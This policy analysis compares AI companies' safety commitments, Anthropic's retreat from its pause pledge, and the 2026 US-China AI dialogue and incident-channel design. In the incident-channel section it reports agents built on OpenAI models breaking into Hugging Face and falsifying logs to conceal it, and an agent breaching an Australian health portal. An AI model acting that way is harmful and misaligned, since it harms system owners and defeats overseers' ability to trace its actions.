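Seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud business. The table compares the Seoul text with the English version of the Chinese commitments in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). Roman numerals refer to the numbered commitments in each text.

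| Subject | Seoul | China |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources (VI) | Name a leader and set up safety teams (I) |
| Testing | Assess risk throughout a model's life; consider outside evaluations (I) | Test models with red-teaming experts before release or update (II) |
| Limits | Publish thresholds for intolerable risk, with examples (II) | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" (I) |
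| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy if safeguards cannot contain the risk (IV) | No equivalent |
| Openness | Publish a framework by the Paris summit; report on carrying it out (preamble, VII) | Disclose safety measures, abilities and limitations (V); no framework or deadline |
| Outsiders | Explain what part governments, academics and the public play (VIII) | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" (preamble) |
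| Security | Protect unreleased model weights (preamble, III) | Protect data and infrastructure; run penetration tests (III, IV) |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | Adopt appropriate safety measures (I) |
| Research | Give priority to risks to society (preamble) | Study agents and robots, and share findings (VI) |

Both texts include similar commitments on testing, internal responsibility and openness about what models can do. They differ most on stopping, since the Chinese text requires signatories to define a baseline but doesn't specify what they must do if a model crosses it. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to show support for AI as a source of economic growth and may have thought red lines too restrictive. The Chinese text is more thorough on data security and also covers open-source models, a particular strength of Chinese developers.

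The Chinese commitments do not mention the Seoul commitments, which came seven months earlier. Singer still infers from the similar and sometimes identical wording that the Chinese drafters used Seoul as a model. He points out that China often launches its own version of an idea before endorsing a foreign one. For example, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley declaration. Leaving out Seoul may have made the text easier to defend in Beijing. It also means that only Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed both sets of commitments, have told foreign and Chinese audiences that they accept these duties.

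The Chinese text became somewhat more similar to the Seoul commitments in July 2025. At a conference in Shanghai, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, presented an expanded version with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. According to Secrss, a Chinese security news site, the new version added international cooperation on safety and the prevention of frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. Its absence may not mean much, because research bodies presented the new version and planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing afterwards.

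### Who published a framework

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories that had not.

| Home of the developer | Signed | Published | Had not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
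| China | 3 | 0 | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 (G42) | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada, France and South Korea | 4 | 2 (Cohere, Naver) | Mistral, Samsung |

IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. The other six had published no comparable document, so they clearly missed the Paris deadline. Nvidia probably missed it too, since it had signed only days earlier and an older edition of METR's list, which already includes xAI's draft, shows no framework from Nvidia.

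The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the latest figures, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, but it covers only nine developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks. Z.ai and Mistral had signed but still had no framework more than a year after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. As a group, the Chinese companies have the worst record, but Mistral is French, so the problem is not confined to one side of the US-China rivalry.

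Publishing a framework is also weak evidence of its quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all 12 frameworks and found that a company adopting every best practice already in use among them would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Much of the wording was so vague that the assessors found it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments, and a foreign competitor would find it even harder.

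### What the frameworks treat as too dangerous

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Most thresholds describe an ability in words. OpenAI sets its "High" level for biology at a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Its "Critical" level includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at the High level and as early as development at the Critical level.

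G42, an Emirati company, has published roughly the same kind of safety limits as OpenAI, an American one. This suggests that such limits need not depend on political alignment. G42's framework covers biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and it sets conditions for halting both deployment and development. Its biological threshold includes a model that helps someone with only introductory biology experience develop a weapon. The two companies' thresholds are still hard to compare, since G42 and OpenAI could test the same model and disagree about whether its help was meaningful.

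China's nearest equivalent is a risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025. It separates yellow lines, which give early warning, from red lines, at which a developer should suspend work. The laboratory then applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) to seven areas of risk, including cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and deception by AI systems. For each area, the laboratory considers where people would use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment under the same title in February 2026.

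The framework shows that Chinese researchers can write the kind of document promised in Seoul, including an instruction to stop, which the industry commitments lack. But the laboratory did not sign in Seoul, and the framework does not bind Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI.

### What Chinese companies have done since

CAICT has drafted commitments for Chinese developers and also tested their models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models (two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu) and rated nine of them medium risk. CAICT announced a new round for 2026 and recruited companies through the industry alliance. Testing by an outside body goes further than a company's own assurance, but most of the reported results are anonymous, so foreign readers cannot tell which developers have problems or whether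 they have fixed them.

Individual companies also changed their practices in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot AI's Kimi. Rivals may learn more from such changes than from another joint promise like the one of December 2024, because releasing a model in stages means giving up some early users, while signing an unenforceable text requires almost no sacrifice.

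Zhipu's record is the most puzzling because it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, even though its chief executive had endorsed a far stricter commitment. The chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. No other chief executive among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had signed.

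### Pauses that depend on competitors

Under the Seoul text, a company should stop if it cannot contain a severe risk, whatever its competitors do. Several American developers have since moved away from that position, and Anthropic's change is the best documented.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set safeguards for each level of dangerous capability and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this pledge had exceptions from the start. The first version allowed one in an "extreme emergency", and the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection.

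In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what others did, but turned many of the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it will adopt only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its pledge was binding. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic made the change partly because unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

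The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive pause.

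Whether a promise of "I stop if you stop" supports cooperation depends largely on where developers start. If two developers adopt this rule while both are paused, each has a reason to keep pausing. If they adopt it at full speed, neither ever has to slow down, and both can truthfully claim to be following it. Anthropic has moved its starting point away from restraint. Under its old policy, it began with demanding safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with less demanding safeguards and may add to them.

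Making restraint depend on a clear lead weakens the promise further. Only one developer can have a clear lead at a time, so if every developer adopted the condition, at most one would have to hold back, and in a close race none would. A Chinese company that caught up with its American competitor would release that competitor from its promise, and vice versa.

A joint pause may not last if the companies cannot see what the others are doing. If there were a 10% chance each month that one company wrongly concluded that the other had resumed, a six-month pause would have about a 53% chance of surviving. If inspections cut the monthly chance to 2%, the pause would have about an 89% chance. Anthropic says that the commitments it makes contingent on competitors apply where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The value of these commitments between American and Chinese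 developers therefore depends on what evidence could justify that confidence.

The Future of Life Institute's outside reviewers, who included the head of an AI safety institute in Beijing, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. They accused the companies of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute has long campaigned for slower development, so it is not neutral on pauses, but the companies' own documents show the changes.

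The institute also examined announcements in which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, an idea that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised again in September 2026. The pause described in the announcements would require several well-resourced companies, including American and Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The announcements did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. If five companies had to agree and each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of a pause would be 33%.

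Williams and Freund initially disliked Anthropic's change to its pledge but came to see it more favourably. They think admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow, and they value its new reports on overall risk. But they note that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously. The old pledge had partly constrained the company, but Anthropic rewrote it before facing any consequences for breaking it. A Chinese developer may reasonably expect Anthropic to do the same with its next pledge.

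A developer can also promise to strengthen its safeguards if a competitor does better. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that has more effective safeguards, provided the cost is comparable. A Chinese developer that built a better defence against misuse could then lead Anthropic to improve its own without any negotiation. Companies do not have to make such promises at the same time, because one can go first without losing much.

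### The White House Accord seen from abroad

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

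A Chinese official could see the accord as ordinary domestic policy. Governments find it easiest to deal with their own companies, and China's 2024 commitments were just as national. Singer, an American observer, welcomed those commitments as a sign of convergence rather than treating them as an alliance against the United States. None of the accord's reported provisions is directed at China.

The same official would also have noticed that Trump vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI. A government would have reason to sign an unenforceable accord whether it wanted restraint or wanted to win a race, so the signing should do little to change Beijing's view of American intentions. Publishing the auditors' findings would reveal more, especially if they embarrassed an American company. The signatories could also invite foreign developers to adopt the same controls, which would make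 it harder to portray the signatories as an exclusive group.

### Whether companies can agree where governments cannot

Singer hoped that companies on both sides of the Pacific could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent. This hope has some basis, because the Seoul and Chinese texts overlap and developers in different countries face some of the same accidents and attackers. American competitors already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They have agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous new abilities. The forum reported in February 2026 that its members had done so, but gave no details.

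Extending this to Chinese companies would quickly involve both governments. The industry ministry guides the Chinese alliance and houses CAICT, so the alliance's commitments have some official backing. An earlier pledge by the alliance formed the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. These government ties also limit what the companies can promise. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Chinese developers for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance. A developer that does so would probably need its government's approval before offering a foreign competitor a pause.

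American companies are less independent than they may look from Beijing. Within days of Anthropic releasing its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended under an export-control directive. A company that cannot decide whether to keep its own product on the market is in a weak position to bargain with a competitor in a rival country.

Competition law is another obstacle. The European Union's rules forbid competitors to agree on limits to technical development, and China's Anti-Monopoly Law has a similar prohibition, though both allow exemptions. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, because companies may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Agreeing on how to test a model carries much less legal risk for developers than agreeing on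 a date to stop training. Publishing a conditional pledge avoids a formal agreement, which may be part of its appeal, but a joint pause would probably need government approval on both sides.

Companies also have no good way to check on one another. The Future of Life Institute's index relied mainly on public information and had to assume company reports were truthful. Its reviewers found that almost no developer had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. A competitor would need much more evidence than this before it stopped training a valuable model.

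Legislation can make a company's safety commitments more reliable in its own country. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that ignores its framework now risks legal penalties. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents vary. SB 53 allows 15 days in most cases, New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, and the European Union's code of practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on severity. American and Chinese companies could adopt the shortest of these deadlines without agreeing to slow down, and companies in either country could start reporting to their own government before those in the other did.

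## The US-China talks on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

When a developer reports an AI accident to its own government, people abroad learn of it only if that government passes the warning on. In September 2026, almost three years after their first high-level discussion of AI risk, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, through which each would warn the other of serious AI incidents. Throughout that period, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, and China worked to replace those chips. The talks are therefore a current case of hedged cooperation. A new American chip rule strained them in November 2026.

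### From Woodside to Lima

The two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023 at Woodside, south of San Francisco, where Presidents Biden and Xi were meeting. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. The two presidents authorised further talks.

Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Americans wanted to discuss the risk of an accident that could hurt both countries, but the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic worry and soon turned to American export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American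 proposal to limit a capability.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal". The statement left both governments free to use AI in early warning or planning, although accounts often describe it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. It included no means of verification. The two governments probably managed to agree because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so neither gave up an advantage.

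He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found that it was not particularly interested. The US and China held no further official talks devoted to AI until September 2026.

### Why the talks resumed

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May.

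The US and Chinese governments may have been alarmed about different things. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, said that many Chinese technologists admired Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some doubted they would ever catch up. China may have returned to the talks because it feared an accident, falling further behind, or both. The reason affects the negotiations, because a government worried about accidents wants warnings of them, while one worried about falling behind wants chips.

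At the May summit, Trump and Xi agreed to open talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two governments had held the first session during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

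A later ministry statement, reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, placed the dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, with Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in charge. Both men are senior enough to get decisions from their presidents, and they already meet regularly. But they also negotiate over tariffs and minerals, so either side can easily make progress on safety conditional on a concession elsewhere. The naval officers who reviewed collisions under the 1972 agreement did not also negotiate tariffs.

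### Two texts for one agreement

After Xi's visit to Washington, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese account is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh item.

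| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
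| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such item |

Apart from the names, the two texts are nearly identical, which suggests that officials had negotiated most of the wording together. The real disagreement is over the term in the last row. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. After the talks he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

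Using two names let each government present the same agreement differently at home. Trump had said before the summit he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. The talks looked less like a step towards regulation under his own label, and he could claim that Xi had adopted it.

Beijing could keep using the word it uses at the United Nations. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun tied the dialogue to China's demand that the UN play the central role in governing AI. The Chinese government also avoided endorsing a word that researchers use for AI far beyond human ability, a prospect its delegation had dismissed in Geneva.

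The double naming does little harm while the White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI. It could cause trouble if an official understood the term as researchers do and concluded that an ordinary agent breaking into a website was not an "SI incident". The two governments could avoid this by defining incidents by what happened instead of by the kind of system involved.

The promise in both texts of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" may matter more. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Chinese journalists that fairness includes not pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages", according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, but the American government openly intends to stay ahead in AI. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, had noticed the same vagueness in the statements after the May summit and called it "a mutually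 useful ambiguity". It makes agreement easier, but it also lets Beijing describe the next American chip restriction as breaking a promise that Washington doesn't think it made.

### The speech, the chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (Reuters, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The aim was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

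On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule restricting Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. Reuters and Global Times (2026) give that date, while Tseng's account puts it a day earlier. The rule also increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. According to the Bloomberg report in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so Bessent's department drafted it at about the time he was promising closer cooperation on safety.

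The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (Reuters, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, although China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the rule and the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

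#### Whether the rule undid the reassurance

The rule did not stop the leaders from discussing AI, and China did not publicly withdraw from the dialogue in response. Beijing still seems to believe that the United States is willing to talk about accidents, but the rule gave it less reason to believe that the United States would forgo a decisive lead. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, said in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that he thought the United States wanted to manage risks jointly while retaining its technological advantage.

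A policy like that fits the definition of hedged cooperation, and the rule shows why hedging by one rival can worry the other. It can make cooperation safer for the United States but more dangerous for China. With a larger lead in computing power, the United States can better survive being cheated, so it can take more risks in cooperating. China, with less computing power, would fall further behind if it alone held back. As in the stag hunt, it would therefore need more trust in its rival to justify restraint.

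China's mild public reaction is weak evidence that it felt reassured, because it may have had other reasons for restraint. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero suggested that Chinese officials had an incentive to stay on good terms with Trump, since they could see that his advisers disagreed about chips. Beijing also had reason to think the rule was not aimed at the talks. The administration had moved to close loopholes after allegations of Chinese spying led Nvidia's chief executive to resign.

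The timing still made the rule more damaging than it had to be. Bessent could have told He Lifeng privately that a restriction was coming and that the incident channel would go ahead regardless. Perhaps he did, but neither government has said so. If he did not, Chinese officials had to work out for themselves how his speech fitted with his department's rule.

### What the leaders agreed about guardrails

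The record of the Shenzhen summit shows at most that Trump announced an intention to agree on AI guardrails with Xi. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", and at the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins." According to the NPR report in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The main claim from the summit was that the two leaders had already agreed on "minimum guardrails", as in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). However, the reported Chinese account supports only closer communication and cooperation, and the White House had not published its own account by 20 November.

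Bessent's claim that the leaders had also agreed on military AI has a similar weakness. No written statement from the talks includes it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out. Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways, saying in one sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and then that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles on its own would break the first rule but probably not the second. The Lima statement was much narrower, but both governments had put it in writing.

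It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Korea Times took "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, it did take place, since Trump and Xi discussed AI there. But China's commerce ministry had promised another session of the dialogue before the end of the month, and Bessent had described an exchange of testing practices, which needs specialists and more time than two presidents have. As of 24 November, neither government appears to have announced such a session or said that the incident channel was open.

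Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. A joint text from that meeting defining what counts as an AI incident would be better evidence of progress than another warm reception.

### How an incident channel would have to work

The 1963 US-Soviet hotline needed little more than machines and translators, because leaders already knew when they had something urgent to say. A US-China channel for AI incidents would also need reports from companies, since a government may not know what its developers' systems have done. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major developers to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about.

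The threshold for issuing a warning is the hardest part to negotiate. The warning may come after the damage if the threshold is too high, while a low one may produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them carefully. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several triggers. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reported that earlier talks had considered incidents that reach the level of national security.

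The Australian government said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals. The table covers a hypothetical version of this incident, in which the portal was Chinese, to show how much the choice matters.

| Possible trigger | Suggested by | Would the breach count? |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country | Triolo | Yes |
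| Serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown | Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | Only if it disrupted care or caused heavy losses |
| An incident that reaches the level of national security | Earlier US-China talks | Possibly, depending on whose records the agent reached |
| Damage to nuclear command or similarly critical systems, with quick word to the leaders | Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution | Almost certainly not |

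#### The same breach in China

Chinese administrators would probably notice first that someone using American servers had entered the portal. The intruder's logs might be unreliable. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. Chinese rules give most network operators only hours to report a serious cyber incident, so officials in Beijing might learn of the breach the same day, with no obvious reason to think it was an accident.

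OpenAI would then have to connect the breach to its own agent, which in the Hugging Face case took about a week after the attack ended, by the company's own account. Its duty to report might also be weak. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control mainly when someone dies or is injured, and it allows up to 15 days to report to a state office. If nobody had a legal duty to tell Washington, the channel would depend on OpenAI volunteering the information.

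Someone in Washington would then have to judge the report and write the alert. Triolo expected this to require dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions. CAISI could understand what the agent had done, but it has no established counterpart in the Chinese government. China might prefer an office in a ministry that can order a portal offline.

A useful alert would give the time of the breach, the system affected, the addresses the agent used, whether the activity had stopped and whom to call. Other details would be harder to share safely. If the agent had found a flaw nobody knew about, China could use a full description to repair the portal, but its intelligence services could also use it to enter similar systems elsewhere. If the Americans left out the flaw, the portal would stay exposed. They might resolve this by describing a repair without explaining how the agent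 got in. China would also have secrets to protect, including what the portal held and how it detected the intruder.

Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had attacked on purpose could call the attack an accident. An alert would be more convincing if it reached Beijing before it noticed the break-in, since a deliberate attacker would rarely reveal one that was still undetected.

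As a rough illustration, suppose Chinese officials think 20% of such breaches are accidents, and expect Washington to send an early alert through a reliable channel after 80% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks. By Bayes' rule, an alert raises the chance of an accident from 20% to 80%, while the absence of one lowers it to 5%. Beijing would therefore treat silence as evidence of an attack. If Washington is silent only because OpenAI has not yet reported the breach, Beijing will be more confident in the wrong conclusion than it would have been without a channel. Domestic reporting has to work before the channel opens, or Beijing at least has to know how slow it is.

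After the alert, China would want to know whether OpenAI still held any of the health data and what it had changed to prevent a repeat. The two sides could answer such questions at a regular review, like the one the American and Soviet navies held each year. Without follow-up, a second breach a month later would make the first explanation look false.

#### What remains unspecified

The governments have settled very little of this in public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public word on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The published September texts also leave these points open:

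- whether a government must reply, and how quickly;
- whether the channel covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents;
- whether the recipient may share an alert with companies or other countries;
- whether the sender can decline to name the developer;
- whether the channel stays open if the trade talks break down.

The two militaries also plan a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI agent entered a military network, officials would need to know which communication line to use.

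### The sceptics and the replies to them

American sceptics suspect that China mainly wants time and chips. After the May summit, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing hoped to prevent new tariffs and export controls. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, thought the three summits had served Xi's purpose to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Remler described how China could say it is behind in AI, ask for allowances and get better terms than its rival. He wanted American negotiators to base their expectations on national interests. The Los Angeles Times cited China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cyber talks with the Obama administration as cases that Washington came to regret.

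The chip rule counters part of this objection. Three days before Trump met Xi, his administration made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips, so the talks had not spared China that measure. They may still have softened others. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group counted an easing of the technology embargo among China's gains, and the United States still licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The safest response is to keep the incident channel out of the bargaining. If a government trades access to chips for warnings about incidents, it will get those warnings only as long as it keeps providing access. Placing the dialogue under the trade talks makes that separation harder to maintain.

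Some Americans also object that talks slow a race the United States can win, though an incident channel does not require either country to slow down. Aalok Mehta, an AI policy specialist at CSIS, said in the spring that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks on AI governance, because they saw a winner-takes-all race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited September results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. He still saw value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure.

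Chinese sceptics distrust Washington's motives for the talks. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators argued that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, and predicted that it would tighten its controls anyway, which it did with the November rule. Some sceptics also doubt that China is responsible for addressing the danger. Scott Kennedy of CSIS described the Chinese view as "multiple races", with Chinese companies concentrating on uses of AI in industry while American ones pursue AGI. If only American companies are trying to build something they may lose control of, Beijing can ask why China should accept limits. Remler and others doubt that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims.

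This objection is stronger against joint limits on development than against a warning line. Notification does not restrict any Chinese capability, and the Hugging Face and Australian breaches both involved agents built on American models. If the channel had existed that summer, the United States would have had to make the embarrassing calls. China could gain a good deal from receiving such calls, whichever country is ahead.

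### Unofficial dialogues

Experts outside government kept discussing these questions when the official talks stopped. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought American and Chinese specialists together on AI and national security since 2019. Scientists from China and the West have also met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. But at the official talks in Geneva two months later, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic question.

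Officials also use unofficial visitors to send messages. On 23 October Wang Yi met John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board of trustees, and the columnist Thomas Friedman. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", which goes well beyond exchanging views and warnings. The remark committed neither government to anything, and Washington did not have to answer it.

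The experts could test the channel by having an American and a Chinese team each write an alert about the same imaginary breach. The teams would then exchange alerts and check whether the recipients understood what had happened and what to do next. The exercise would need no secret data or government permission to share chips, and it would reveal disagreements about the threshold before a real agent crossed it.

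## Competing AI organisations and the states that join more than one

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 has only two parties. Other governments that want a say in AI can join organisations led by one power or the other. The United States launched Pax Silica, which deals with the AI supply chain, in December 2025, and China followed with WAICO in July 2026. Both groups affect safety cooperation, although testing models is not a stated purpose of either. This is because most members of the testing network also belong to one of them, and a government that has to choose a side may find it harder to compare test results with governments on the other side.

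### What WAICO's members signed

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) put the total at 38 by mid-August.

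Members also have to approve the agreement at home. China's legislature did so on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 to do so. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that both the agreement and Russia's decree accepting it take effect on 26 November. That date may apply only to the decree, since the first member to ratify, China, did so only 20 days earlier.

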